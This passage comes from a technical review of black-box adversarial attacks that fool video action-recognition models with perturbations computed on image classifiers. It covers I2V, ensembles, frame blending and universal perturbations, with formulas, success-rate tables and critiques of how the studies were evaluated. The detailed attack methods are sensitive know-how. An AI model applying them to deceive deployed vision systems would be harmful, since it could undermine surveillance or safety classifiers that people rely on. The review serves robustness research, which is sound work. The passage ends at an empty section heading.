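Wei and colleagues chose the layer, step size and number of steps by comparing success rates against video models trained on Kinetics-400, and then reported results against such models. An attacker with no access to a video model could not make these comparisons, so the Kinetics figures are probably somewhat optimistic. This affects the UCF-101 figures only slightly less, because the targets there are versions of the same models trained further on UCF-101. The effect is limited because they compared only four layers per model and tuned only two other settings.

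I2V also responds differently to its search settings than attacks on the classification loss do. The earlier results on a 3D-convolutional network showed that twenty iterations of those attacks can transfer much worse than a single step. I2V had lower success rates with a small step size and few steps, which Wei and colleagues attributed to underfitting. With a larger step size, it needed fewer steps to reach a good result. Lu and colleagues likewise saw no overfitting between 20 and 500 steps. This does not show that feature losses are the reason, however, because attacks on the classification loss did not overfit either when the target was an object detector. Overfitting may be less visible when the surrogate and target perform different tasks, as they do here.

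### Why ResNet-101 is the best single surrogate

I2V perturbations made on ResNet-101 had an average success rate 17 percentage points higher than those made on AlexNet on Kinetics-400, and 19 points higher on UCF-101. The gap was larger for SqueezeNet and VGG-16. Wei and colleagues attribute ResNet-101's lead to the 3D ResNets in all six target models, whose features are probably more similar to those of a 2D ResNet than to those of the other image models.

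Their similarity measurements fit this only in part. On clean videos, ResNet-101 had the highest cosine similarity with the video model in all nine comparisons that Wei and colleagues list in the supplement, which cover three blocks of three targets. SqueezeNet came second in all nine, and AlexNet was last or tied for last. But AlexNet was the second-best surrogate on both datasets, and SqueezeNet was the weakest on Kinetics-400. The surrogate with the highest similarity did transfer best, but with only four surrogates this is weak support, and the measure has other problems, as the previous section explained.

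If a close match of architecture helps, ResNet-101's lead over AlexNet should be larger against the three 101-layer targets than against the three 50-layer ones. It was, averaging 18 points compared with 16 on Kinetics-400, and 23 compared with 16 on UCF-101. But with only three targets in each group, and only 101 videos on UCF-101, these differences could easily be due to chance.

A surrogate with an architecture similar to the target's does not always produce a stronger attack. When Lu and colleagues used DR to attack DeepLabv3, a segmentation network built on ResNet-101, perturbations from VGG-16 did more harm than perturbations from ResNet-152. On two sets of photographs, the network's score for overlap with the correct regions fell to 17.2 and 21.8 with VGG-16, compared with 22.7 and 27.0 with ResNet-152. Similarity between two ResNets can therefore matter less than other properties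 of the surrogate. The result does not contradict the explanation for video, because the attack was DR rather than I2V and the target was an image network.

One such property could be that ResNets are good surrogates in general. Their skip connections carry a layer's output past the next layers, and gradients flow back along the same path, which may make the perturbations depend less on the details of any one layer. The standard versions of AlexNet, SqueezeNet and VGG-16 used here have no skip connections. Since every target was a 3D ResNet, the experiment cannot separate this explanation from the one Wei and colleagues prefer. Testing another kind of target, such as a video transformer, would help distinguish the two.

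### Using several image models at once

An attacker who does not know the target's architecture cannot know which surrogate suits it. Wei and colleagues therefore also optimise one perturbation against several image models at the same time. Their ensemble attack, ENS-I2V, minimises the sum of the cosine similarities,

$$\min_{\delta}\ \sum_{n=1}^{N} \cos\!\big(g_l^{n}(x^i+\delta),\; g_l^{n}(x^i)\big) \quad \text{while} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon ,$$

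where $g_l^n$ stands for the chosen layer of the $n$-th model. The models need not have layers of the same size, because each cosine compares a model only with itself. With four models, the sum starts near 4 and cannot fall below 0. At each step the gradients of the four terms add up, and a pixel value moves most consistently where the models agree. A pattern that disturbs four rather different classifiers is less likely to depend on the quirks of one of them, so it has a better chance of disturbing a fifth network. The cost is four times as high, at 7,680 passes for a clip of 32 frames.

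The ensemble reached an average success rate of 77.9 per cent on Kinetics-400 and 65.7 per cent on UCF-101. This is only about three points above ResNet-101 alone on Kinetics-400, and between three and four on UCF-101. On Kinetics-400, the ensemble did slightly worse than ResNet-101 against three of the six targets. Compared with the average of the four single surrogates, though, it gained 17 points on Kinetics-400 and 21 on UCF-101, and this is the better comparison for an attacker who doesn't know which surrogate to pick. The ensemble mostly helps an attacker avoid a bad surrogate, and it adds little for one who already has reason to choose a ResNet.

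A weakness of the plain sum is that it is the same whether all four cosines are 0.5 or two are 0.1 and two are 0.9, even though in the second case the perturbation has barely affected two of the models. Some layers are also easier to disturb than others, and the search may use its limited pixel budget on those. *Adaptive Cross-Modal Transferable Adversarial Attacks From Images to Videos* (2024), an extended version of the work by the same four researchers, perturbs several layers of several image models together. It replaces the equal weights with adaptive ones, which are recomputed during the attack from each layer's cosine similarity at the previous step. These weights can direct the search towards layers that the perturbation has so far barely changed, but the search still runs separately for each frame.

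## What temporal aggregation does to a perturbation

I2V perturbs each frame independently, but the target model combines the frames. The effects of these perturbations may add up, shrink or vanish, depending on how the target combines them. The calculations below illustrate this with simplified versions of these operations and are not measurements on trained networks.

### Averaging over frames

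Suppose the target computes features for each of $T$ frames and averages them before choosing a label. The perturbation on frame $t$ shifts that frame's features by a vector $d_t$ of length $s$. The average then shifts by $\bar d = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t d_t$, and

$$\|\bar d\|^2 = \frac{s^2}{T}\big(1+(T-1)\rho\big),$$

where $\rho$ is the average cosine similarity between the shifts of two different frames. If all the shifts are equal, $\rho$ is 1 and the full shift $s$ survives. If they are independent with zero mean, $\rho$ is about 0 and the average shifts by about $s/\sqrt{T}$, which is 0.18$s$ for 32 frames. If the attacker perturbs only one frame, the average shifts by $s/32$, or about 0.03$s$.

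If the shifts are even slightly correlated, with $\rho = 0.1$, the average over 32 frames shifts by 0.36$s$, twice as far as with independent shifts. Frame-wise perturbations are probably somewhat correlated, because neighbouring frames look alike and I2V gives identical frames identical perturbations.

I2V's loss also makes the shifts in different frames partly agree. Suppose a scene is almost still, so every frame has nearly the same clean features $a$, and the attack turns these into vectors $b_t$ of the same length, at right angles to $a$ and to each other. Every shift $b_t - a$ then shares the term $-a$, so any two shifts have a cosine of one half, and the average shift over 32 frames has length 0.72$s$. The clean features disappear from the average, while the new ones shrink to 0.18 of their length because they differ from frame to frame. The true class loses its support without any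 one wrong class gaining much, which can be enough for an untargeted attack but would be a serious problem for a targeted one. The effect on a real target should be smaller, because its features will not turn as far as the surrogate's.

### Filters over time

A 3D convolution multiplies neighbouring frames by weights, which can be negative, and adds the results. The table shows how two such filters change the perturbation of one pixel value over four frames. One filter averages each pair of neighbouring frames, and the other subtracts each frame from the next.

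| Perturbation over four frames | After averaging neighbours | After subtracting neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Constant: (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Alternating: (1, −1, 1, −1) | (0, 0, 0) | (−2, 2, −2) |
| Slower change: (1, 1, −1, −1) | (1, 0, −1) | (0, −2, 0) |
| One frame: (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (1, −1, 0) |

Averaging neighbouring frames leaves the constant perturbation unchanged and cancels the alternating one, while subtracting them cancels the constant one and doubles the alternating one. More generally, if a perturbation oscillates at $\omega$ radians per frame, averaging neighbours multiplies its amplitude by $|\cos(\omega/2)|$ and subtracting them multiplies it by $2|\sin(\omega/2)|$. Faster oscillation, up to a change of sign at every frame, therefore increases the amplitude left after subtraction and reduces the amplitude left after averaging, so neither a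 temporally consistent nor a temporally inconsistent perturbation is best against every target. A loss that makes neighbouring frames distinct, such as the one Kim and colleagues use, should help most against targets that compare frames.

Few filters in a trained network will be as simple as these two. I3D's inflated filters all start as averaging filters, but training can change them a great deal. *Just One Moment* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2020) examined a trained I3D whose first layer spans five frames. The average magnitudes of its weights were 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.10, so the fifth frame had more weight than the other four together. A filter with exactly these weights, all positive, would multiply a constant perturbation by 0.17 and an alternating one by 0.09, so neither would vanish. The real weights also differ in sign, which the magnitudes do not show.

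Networks also skip frames. I3D's first layer has a temporal stride of 2, so it computes an output only at every second frame. If the subtraction filter in the table did this, it would turn the alternating perturbation into (−2, −2), a constant that a later averaging layer would preserve. In SlowFast, the slow pathway takes every fourth frame and the fast pathway takes them all. A perturbation that changes sign at every frame therefore reaches the slow pathway as a constant pattern and the fast pathway as an alternating one.

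Nonlinear layers can also change whether a perturbation survives averaging. The sequence (−2, 2, −2, 2) averages to 0, but if the clean values are zero, a ReLU turns it into (0, 2, 0, 2), which averages to a shift of 1. If the clean values are strongly negative, the same ReLU removes the perturbation. The table is exact only for a network's first layer, where the filters act directly on pixels. In later layers, a perturbation with the same pixel values on every frame can shift each frame's features differently, because the scene behind it moves.

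### Attention over time

Attention also takes a weighted average over frames, but the weights depend on the content. In TimeSformer's temporal step, a patch compares its query vector $q$ with a key vector $k_t$ from the patch at the same location in each frame. The output is a weighted sum of value vectors $v_t$ from those patches:

$$\sum_t \alpha_t v_t, \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad z_t = \frac{q\cdot k_t}{\sqrt{d}},$$

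where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting the Transferability of Video Adversarial Examples via Temporal Translation*, describe a related operation in the NL models, whose five non-local blocks each compute a weighted sum over all positions.

With eight frames and equal scores $z_t$, each frame has a weight of 0.125, as in a plain average. If a perturbation raises one frame's score by 2, that frame's weight increases to 0.51. Raising the score by 4 increases the weight to 0.89, and lowering it by 2 reduces the weight to 0.02. A perturbation can therefore make a single frame dominate the output or contribute almost nothing. If it raises every score by the same amount, the weights do not change, and an equal shift in all the value vectors shifts the output by the same amount.

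An attacker who has the target's gradients can deliberately raise a frame's attention score, but one who has only an image model cannot compute that score, so the change in attention weights may help or hurt the attack. Even when a perturbed frame's weight is close to zero, its perturbation can still reach later layers, because TimeSformer adds the output of temporal attention to the patch's existing features, which are already perturbed.

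### Not knowing which frames the target takes

The attacker perturbs a video file or stream, and the target takes clips from it. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* (2018) identifies three settings that affect an attack: the clip length, the step from one clip to the next, and the starting frame. The paper's attacker knows the first two from having access to the target, but cannot know where in a live stream a clip will begin.

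The experiment behind this concern used BIM on C3D, an early 3D-convolutional network that takes 16 frames. For every test video in UCF-101, it computed perturbations for the same frame at different positions in the clip and compared them by cosine similarity. The average similarity was between 0.32 and 0.47 when the positions differed by one, and the lowest average was 0.17. The attack's success rate fell as the start of the classified clip moved away from the start of the attacked clip, then rose again as it approached the start of the next attacked clip.

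I2V does not have this problem, because the perturbation of a frame depends only on that frame. If the attacker perturbs every frame in the file, any clip the target samples will consist of frames with their own perturbations. Perturbing all 250 frames of a ten-second video takes 15,000 forward and backward passes through the image model, almost eight times as many as a known clip of 32 frames. Published success rates may not include the effect of a mismatch. Wei, Chen and colleagues, for example, attacked clips they had already sampled, so they did not have to guess which frames the target would use.

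An attack that relies on differences between frames is more sensitive to how the target samples them. If the attack changes the sign of the perturbation at every frame of the file and the target takes every second frame, the clip contains a constant perturbation. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* describes two remedies. One trains a 16-frame universal perturbation to work under every cyclic shift, so it can start at any of its frames. The other repeats a single perturbation on every frame, so the starting frame, clip length and spacing don't affect the pattern. By the filter example, however, the repeated perturbation has no direct effect on a first-layer filter that only subtracts neighbouring frames. Both designs were trained with access to C3D.

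Attackers can also save computation by perturbing only some frames, but the target may then sample frames left unperturbed. Huang and colleagues tested two attacks that perturb only key frames on language models that answer questions about videos, computing the perturbations on one such model, Video-LLaMA. Copying each key frame's perturbation onto the frames between it and the next key frame raised the average success rate against the three other models from 13.8 to 18.2 per cent for one attack and from 17.3 to 21.6 per cent for the other. It made no difference against Video-LLaMA itself. A copied perturbation does not fit the later frame's content exactly, but the benefit of covering more frames evidently outweighed this loss. The surrogate was a video model and the task was not action recognition, so the size of the gain may not carry over to an attack such as I2V.

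Averaging scores over several test clips is another obstacle for an attacker who perturbs only part of a video. Suppose a system averages its probabilities over ten clips. On each clean clip, it gives the true action 0.7 and the strongest rival 0.2. On each successfully attacked clip, it gives the true action 0 and the rival 1. With three attacked clips, the averages are 0.49 and 0.44, so the label stays correct. A fourth changes them to 0.42 and 0.52, and the label becomes wrong. A single attacked clip cannot outweigh the other nine, however strong its perturbation, because a probability cannot exceed 1. This limit does not apply when a system averages features instead of probabilities.

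### Attacks on only a few frames

Two white-box attacks fooled video models by changing very few frames, even though the dilution calculated above suggests that an attacker should perturb as many frames as possible. Both attacks computed their perturbations with the gradients of a video model, which are unavailable to an attacker who has only an image classifier.

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos*, attacked networks that extract features from each frame with a convolutional network, pass them through a recurrent layer, and average the outputs. (The first author is Xingxing Wei, not the Zhipeng Wei who led the work on I2V.) Writing $E_t$ for the perturbation on frame $t$, they minimise

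$$\lambda \sum_{t=1}^{T} \|E_t\|_2 \;-\; J\big(f(x+E),\,y\big),$$

where the constant $\lambda$ controls how much the size of the perturbation counts. The sum adds up the lengths of the perturbations without squaring them, which encourages the search to leave whole frames unchanged. A mask can also restrict the attack to chosen frames.

On 40-frame UCF-101 videos, perturbing only the first eight frames fooled the network every time. The success rate was 91.8 per cent with four frames and 59.7 per cent with one. However, the attack penalises large changes without capping them, and it compensated for fewer frames with a stronger perturbation. The reported average change to the pixels rose from 0.07 with all 40 frames to 1.93 with one, so these success rates are not directly comparable with those at a fixed budget of 16.

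Wei, Zhu and colleagues explain the result by propagation: the recurrent layer carries the disturbance from perturbed frames into clean ones. When they perturbed the first eight frames of four example videos, the network also misclassified clean frames that followed. In one video, it labeled the last four frames correctly again, so the effect can fade.

Propagation alone does not cancel the dilution, though. Suppose a recurrent layer updates its state by

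$$h_t = (1-z)\,h_{t-1} + z\,c_t ,$$

where $c_t$ contains the information from frame $t$ and $z$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If the perturbation shifts only $c_1$, by $s$, the shift persists in later states, but the average of all $T$ states moves by at most $s/T$. The layer has spread the disturbance over time without enlarging it. In an LSTM or a GRU (gated recurrent unit, a simpler relative), learned gates take the place of the fixed $z$ and depend on both the state and the current frame. If the first frame disturbs the state so much that $z$ falls to 0.01 for the next 39 frames, the last state still contains 68 per cent of what was there after the first frame. The later, clean frames then barely count.

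A comparison of recurrent networks with plain averaging is consistent with memory playing an important role. Wei, Zhu and colleagues perturbed the first 20 of 40 frames and tested every combination of source and target among four networks that differed in how they combined the frames.

| Target | Made on simple recurrent (%) | Made on LSTM (%) | Made on GRU (%) | Made on averaging (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
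| Simple recurrent | 95.2 | 84.1 | 81.8 | 84.1 |
| LSTM | 95.2 | 100 | 92.4 | 96.8 |
| GRU | 95.2 | 97.1 | 100 | 95.2 |
| Averaging | 71.0 | 76.8 | 66.7 | 87.3 |

Perturbations made on the averaging network fooled the LSTM and the GRU more often than the averaging network itself. A poor match between source and target does not easily explain this result, which suggests that the recurrent layers made the networks easier to fool when half the frames were clean. But perturbing 20 frames fooled the averaging network in 87 per cent of cases. Averaging halves a shift common to all the perturbed frames, and the remaining half can be enough for an attacker who has the gradients. The high transfer rates are weak evidence about image surrogates, because the source was always a video network and the experiment varied the recurrent part, not the network that processes each frame.

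Hwang and colleagues attacked one frame of a 32-frame clip in networks without recurrence. They ran 30 steps of BIM on 4,000 Kinetics-400 videos, ten per class. Their targets were I3D, SlowFast and ir-CSN (interaction-reduced channel-separated network), which splits up the 3D convolution to save computation. For each model, they tested every frame position and chose the most vulnerable one.

| Target | Frame attacked | Success, budget 2 (%) | Budget 4 (%) | Budget 8 (%) | Budget 16 (%) |
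|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 31st | 83 | 95 | 99 | 100 |
| SlowFast | 29th | 73 | 90 | 96 | 98 |
| ir-CSN | 1st | 60 | 79 | 91 | 97 |

Unlike the sparse attack, this one limits the change to every pixel, so stronger changes to the remaining frame cannot explain its success at a budget of 16. It succeeds partly because I3D and SlowFast do not use all frames equally. In I3D, the first convolution and the pooling layer after it each have a temporal stride of 2, which reduces 32 frames to eight steps. Together with the uneven filter weights, this makes every fourth frame, from the third to the 31st, much more vulnerable than the frames between. In SlowFast, the vulnerable frames are the eight that both pathways take. Attacking one of these frames therefore disturbs closer to an eighth of the network's input than a thirty-second.

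Uneven use of frames cannot be the whole explanation, because ir-CSN has no stride in its first layers and was vulnerable at every frame position. Attacking even its least vulnerable frame succeeded 75.4 per cent of the time at a budget of 16. More generally, dilution weakens a perturbation, but what remains may still be enough to change the label. An attacker with the target's gradients can push one frame's features a long way in exactly the direction that changes the label. A perturbation computed on an image classifier probably pushes them less efficiently, so the attacker has more reason to perturb every frame.

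The same unevenness creates a problem when the attacker does not know where the clip starts. Hwang and colleagues dealt with it by adding a universal perturbation to four frames in every 32, for example the 1st, 10th, 19th and 24th. These numbers leave four different remainders when divided by four, so one of the frames always falls on a vulnerable position if the target takes consecutive frames. The success rate exceeded 70 per cent on both I3D and SlowFast when they computed the perturbation from 1,000 videos and used budgets of 32 to 64, at least twice the usual limit. The scheme could fail if the target skips frames. If it took every second frame, starting with the first, the perturbed frames it kept would be the 1st, 10th, 17th and 26th of its clip, and none would fall on I3D's vulnerable positions.

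An attacker who can query the target can find sensitive frames without its weights, but a pure transfer attack gets no feedback from the target. Hwang and colleagues found the same vulnerable positions by adding strong random noise to one frame at a time, and 100 clips were enough to identify them. Ramesh Babu, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Evaluation for Video Models with Reinforcement Learning*, trained one agent to choose frames and another to choose regions within them, using the target's scores as feedback. Across three video models and different kinds of distortion, the attack succeeded on 81 to 96 per cent of UCF-101 videos and needed 306 to 3,243 queries on average.

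The attacker also can't safely guess the right frames from another video model. Wei, Chen and colleagues ranked the frames of 400 Kinetics-400 clips by their importance to six video models, for example by blanking out one frame at a time and measuring the increase in the loss. The rankings of different models correlated only weakly, which motivated an attack that averages gradients over time-shifted clips. Some of the disagreement may be noise, since many Kinetics videos look much the same throughout, so small differences determine the ranking. But Hwang and colleagues, using 4,000 videos, also found that the most vulnerable frame positions differed between models. An attacker who has only an image classifier therefore takes less risk by perturbing every frame.

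## Perturbations that link the frames

An attacker who perturbs every frame can also choose how the perturbations relate to each other. In I2V, they are related only through the content of the frames, so similar frames get similar perturbations. Three attacks from 2023 connect the frames deliberately, still using only image models. Wang and colleagues blend frames and push neighbouring frames apart. Kim and colleagues compute one universal perturbation whose successive frames differ. Chen, Wei and colleagues, in *GCMA*, train a network that generates perturbations. The papers by Wang and colleagues (June 2023) and Kim and colleagues (October 2023) both describe earlier attacks made on image models as ignoring time.

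### Blending pairs of frames

Wang and colleagues keep I2V's cosine loss but apply it to mixtures of frames. A clean blend $u$ and its perturbed counterpart $v$ are

$$u=\sum_{i=1}^{T}\alpha_i\,x^i , \qquad v=\sum_{i=1}^{T}\alpha_i\,(x^i+\delta^i) ,$$

where the weights $\alpha_i$ lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The attack minimises the average cosine similarity between the features of the two:

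$$L_G=\mathbb{E}_{(u,v)}\left[\frac{g_l(u)\cdot g_l(v)}{\|g_l(u)\|\;\|g_l(v)\|}\right].$$

If one weight is 1 and the others are 0, the blend is a single frame and the loss is the same as I2V's. Wang and colleagues instead give two randomly chosen frames a weight of one half each, which produces something like a double exposure. They draw three such combinations, probably for each frame, since three pairs for a whole clip would leave out most of its 32 frames. If so, each step of the attack passes up to three times as many images through the image model as a step of I2V. The features of the clean blends never change, so the attack computes them once and reuses them.

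They use blending so that each frame's gradient contains information from other frames, which they expect to make the gradients more varied and the perturbation less dependent on one model. They tested this on 400 videos from Kinetics-400, with VGG-16 as the surrogate and NL-101 as the target. Blending produced larger gradients than I2V and a higher loss in the target. The higher loss is evidence of better transfer, but the larger gradients explain little of it, because the size of Adam's steps hardly depends on gradient size.

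The formula suggests another explanation. In a blend of frames $i$ and $j$, the perturbation is $(\delta^i+\delta^j)/2$, so

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \delta^i}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial \delta^j}=\frac{1}{2}\,\nabla_v \cos\big(g_l(u),\,g_l(v)\big),$$

where $L$ is the loss for that pair. Both frames receive exactly the same push. If a pixel value changes by +16 in one frame and by −16 in the other, the blend does not change at all, and if both change by +16, the blend changes by the full 16. Blending therefore favours perturbations that agree across frames, and these are the ones that survive when a target averages frames. The perturbations need not become identical, since each frame also has other partners. Wang and colleagues do not measure how alike they become, so this explanation remains untested.

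### Pushing neighbouring frames apart

The other half of the attack is a loss on adjacent frames. Some action recognition methods use the difference between neighbouring frames as a cue for motion, and Wang and colleagues want to spoil such cues. They minimise the average similarity between the features of each perturbed frame and those of the next:

$$L_L=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\frac{g_l(x^i+\delta^i)\cdot g_l(x^{i+1}+\delta^{i+1})}{\|g_l(x^i+\delta^i)\|\;\|g_l(x^{i+1}+\delta^{i+1})\|}.$$

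Suppose two neighbouring frames have the same clean features, (3, 4, 0, 0). An attack could turn both into (1, 0, 5, 0), or turn one into (1, 0, 5, 0) and the other into (1, 0, 0, 5). I2V's loss is the same in both cases, because every perturbed frame has a cosine of 0.12 with its clean version. The adjacency loss differs greatly, because the cosine between the two perturbed frames is 1 in the first case and 0.04 in the second.

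The full attack minimises $L_G+\lambda L_L$ with $\lambda=0.01$, so the adjacency loss $L_L$ mostly matters when perturbations have similar values of the main loss $L_G$. The attack uses the same budget, step size, number of steps and layers as I2V, but it clips changes larger than 16 after every step.

When added to plain I2V, the loss cannot separate the frames of a completely frozen clip. All the frames start with the same tiny perturbation, so their features are identical and the loss has zero gradient, as I2V's own loss does at the clean frame. In a real video, small differences between frames are enough to start the search.

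### What each part contributes

Wang and colleagues reran I2V with its released code and added each part separately. The table gives average success rates over the same six 3D-convolutional targets that Wei and colleagues used. It covers only videos that all six targets classify correctly before perturbation.

| Surrogate | Dataset | I2V (%) | With blending (%) | With adjacency loss (%) | With both (%) |
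|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Kinetics-400 | 57.8 | 59.3 | 58.8 | 62.3 |
| ResNet-101 | Kinetics-400 | 75.8 | 78.6 | 77.6 | 79.6 |
| SqueezeNet | Kinetics-400 | 55.4 | 61.0 | 54.8 | 62.3 |
| VGG-16 | Kinetics-400 | 56.4 | 66.0 | 58.8 | 70.0 |
| AlexNet | UCF-101 | 39.4 | 41.6 | 43.1 | 45.9 |
| ResNet-101 | UCF-101 | 61.2 | 63.5 | 67.3 | 68.8 |
| SqueezeNet | UCF-101 | 36.3 | 41.9 | 36.8 | 44.6 |
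| VGG-16 | UCF-101 | 36.6 | 44.1 | 38.6 | 46.7 |

Blending helped more than the adjacency loss with every surrogate on Kinetics-400. It helped most with VGG-16, raising the success rate by almost ten points. (For the full attack with VGG-16, the rates for the individual targets average 69.5 per cent, half a point lower than the figure in the table.) On UCF-101, the adjacency loss helped more with AlexNet and ResNet-101.

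On Kinetics-400, the effects of the adjacency loss alone are small enough to be due to chance. The drop of 0.6 points with SqueezeNet, for example, is about 15 of 2,400 attacks (400 videos on six targets). But when Wang and colleagues added the adjacency loss to blending, it helped in all eight settings, by 1.0 to 5.3 points. That consistency is more convincing than any single improvement, even though the settings share videos and targets.

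On both datasets, combining blending with the adjacency loss gave a larger gain than the sum of their separate gains for AlexNet, SqueezeNet and VGG-16, but not for ResNet-101. The larger combined gain would make sense if blending pulls the perturbations of different frames together and the adjacency loss keeps neighbouring frames from becoming too similar.

The effect of the adjacency loss depends heavily on its weight. With VGG-16 on Kinetics-400, a weight of 0.01 raised the success rate by 2.3 points, while weights of 0.1 and 0.001 both lowered it by 0.1. On UCF-101, a weight of 0.1 lowered it by 1.5 points. Like the settings of I2V, the weight was tuned on the target models. Blending is less sensitive to its settings. With two or three frames per blend and two to four combinations, it raised the success rate by 6.3 to 8.4 points on UCF-101 and by 8.0 to 9.6 on Kinetics-400. Two combinations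 worked about as well as four, so an attacker could avoid some of the extra computation.

Linking the frames adds less when the surrogate is already good. With an ensemble of the four image models, the full attack raised I2V's success rate from 78.8 to 82.3 per cent on Kinetics-400, and from 68.2 to 72.6 on UCF-101. Wang and colleagues also tried the image model DenseNet-121, with which I2V alone reached 81.7 per cent on Kinetics-400. The adjacency loss raised this to 82.0, blending to 82.6, and both together to 84.0.

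Only part of the difference is due to there being less room for improvement above 80 per cent. The full attack removed 31 per cent of I2V's failures with VGG-16 but only 13 per cent with DenseNet-121. Frame-wise I2V on DenseNet-121 also did slightly better than the linked attack on ResNet-101. An attacker with a mediocre surrogate would therefore gain at least as much from finding a better image model as from linking the frames.

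### A universal perturbation from photographs

Kim and colleagues call their attack BTC-UAP, for Breaking Temporal Consistency and universal adversarial perturbation. It needs neither a video model nor any videos. It computes 32 perturbation frames, $\delta^1$ to $\delta^{32}$, which the attacker can add to any video and repeat until they cover its length.

The training data are 10,000 ImageNet photographs, ten from each class. The algorithm takes the photographs one at a time and updates one perturbation frame with each, starting again at the first frame after the 32nd. Each perturbation frame therefore learns from about 312 photographs. For a photograph $x$ and perturbation frame $n$, the attack minimises the sum of two losses. The adversarial loss is

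$$L_{\text{adv}}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos\big(g_l(x+\eta_k),\;g_l(x+\delta^n)\big),$$

where each $\eta_k$ is random noise of up to 16 per pixel value, and $K$ is 4. This differs from I2V's loss only in the noise, which the attack adds to the clean photograph and not to the perturbed one. The perturbed features therefore have to turn away from several noisy versions of the photograph. Kim and colleagues add the noise to prevent the perturbation from overfitting to the training photographs. It also gives the search a usable gradient from the start, because the clean and perturbed features are no longer nearly identical.

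For the temporal loss, the attack adds neighbouring perturbation frames to the same photograph and treats the results as a short video:

$$L_{\text{temp}}=\sum_{j\in J}\cos\big(g_l(x+\delta^n),\;g_l(x+\delta^{n+j})\big), \qquad J=\{-2,-1,1,2\}.$$

Nothing in this pseudo-video moves, so its frames differ only because of the perturbation, and the loss can fall only if the perturbation makes them differ. For example, perturbation frame 10 has to produce features unlike those of frames 8, 9, 11 and 12, but it may resemble frame 13.

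The two losses have equal weight, whereas Wang and colleagues multiply their adjacency loss by 0.01 and found that 0.1 was already too much with VGG-16. The difference in tasks may explain this. A perturbation for one video can exploit details of each frame, and a heavily weighted adjacency loss may interfere with that. Every frame of a universal perturbation has to work on any picture, so without a temporal loss the frames could converge on much the same pattern.

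Each update needs nine forward passes: four for the noisy photographs, one for the perturbed photograph and four for its neighbours. A single run through the photographs takes 90,000 passes, about as many as I2V needs for 47 clips of 32 frames. After that, attacking another video doesn't require running a network.

To illustrate the effect, Kim and colleagues use an image model to compare the features of every pair of frames in UCF-101 videos. In clean videos, neighbouring frames are the most similar. I2V-UAP, a universal version of I2V, lowers the similarity between all frames. BTC-UAP reverses the pattern seen in clean videos, so that neighbouring frames have low similarity. This confirms that the optimisation achieved its aim on new pictures, but because the features come from an image model, they do not show how a video model combines the frames.

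### How well the universal perturbation transfers

Kim and colleagues compared BTC-UAP with I2V-UAP and with universal versions of four attacks on image classifiers. Those four attacks use momentum, input diversity, shifted copies of the picture (the translation-invariant attack, TI) or copies at different brightness scales (the scale-invariant attack, SI). The table gives average success rates over six targets for perturbations made from ImageNet photographs.

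| Surrogate | Dataset | I2V-UAP (%) | Best of the four image attacks (%) | BTC-UAP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Kinetics-400 | 65.9 | 63.8 (SI) | 79.3 |
| VGG-16 | Kinetics-400 | 52.1 | 54.0 (SI) | 73.4 |
| SqueezeNet | Kinetics-400 | 60.0 | 59.9 (TI) | 64.8 |
| ResNet-101 | UCF-101 | 30.5 | 25.3 (SI) | 52.0 |
| VGG-16 | UCF-101 | 15.5 | 21.3 (TI) | 42.8 |
| SqueezeNet | UCF-101 | 20.9 | 27.5 (TI) | 27.6 |

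BTC-UAP had the highest average in every row, although with SqueezeNet on UCF-101 its lead over TI was only 0.15 points before rounding. SqueezeNet also gained least from the adjacency loss of Wang and colleagues. Two groups using different attacks thus found SqueezeNet to be a weak point, so chance is a less likely explanation for either result.

The figures for TI may be unreliable. With ResNet-101 and VGG-16 on Kinetics-400, its rates are within 0.02 points of the input-diversity attack's on all four SlowFast and TPN targets, but the two attacks differ by five to seven points on the NL targets. Such close agreement between different attacks suggests a copying error in the published table. BTC-UAP's lead is far too large to be affected by this.

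Frames from real videos were no better than photographs for making the perturbations. When Kim and colleagues used frames from UCF-101 videos instead, BTC-UAP made on ResNet-101 reached 79.2 per cent on Kinetics-400 and 51.1 per cent on UCF-101. According to their supplement, they kept the UCF-101 videos used to make perturbations separate from those used for testing. They also computed universal perturbations on video models trained on UCF-101. The best of these, made on SlowFast-101 with an attack that averages gradients over time-shifted clips, averaged 70.9 per cent on Kinetics-400, including 98.7 per cent against SlowFast-101 itself.

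### Videos that were wrong before the attack

These success rates are probably inflated, because Kim and colleagues do not mention excluding videos that the target model misclassifies even without an attack. They chose five Kinetics-400 videos per class at random and define the success rate as the share of attacked videos that the target mislabels. The six Kinetics models correctly classify only 71.4 per cent of clean videos on average, so if every video counts, an attack that changes nothing would have an average success rate of 28.6 per cent.

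A rough check on the UCF-101 results suggests that the attack scores include errors on clean videos. If they do, the weakest attacks should score close to the clean error rate. TPN-101 misclassifies 6.4 per cent of clean videos, and four of the weakest attacks scored between 6.7 and 7.0 per cent against it. Another scored 5.5 per cent, below the clean error rate. This could happen if the perturbation corrected a few labels by accident, or if the clean accuracy was measured on a different part of the dataset.

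If so, the conversion from the first section gives the share of correctly classified videos that each attack caused to be misclassified. For perturbations made on ResNet-101, this share is about 71 per cent for BTC-UAP and 52 per cent for I2V-UAP on Kinetics-400, and about 47 and 23 per cent on UCF-101. BTC-UAP's lead grows, while its absolute success rate falls.

The correction matters most when comparing different papers. Kim and colleagues' 79.3 per cent is not directly comparable with the 82.3 per cent that Wang and colleagues reached with their ensemble, because Wang and colleagues used only videos that every target had classified correctly. Their attack also has an advantage because it is computed for each video. Even after the correction, BTC-UAP comes close to the 75 per cent that frame-wise I2V achieved on Kinetics-400 with the same surrogate, although the videos and clip lengths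 differed. On UCF-101, it falls well short of I2V's 62 per cent.

### Short patterns and shifted starts

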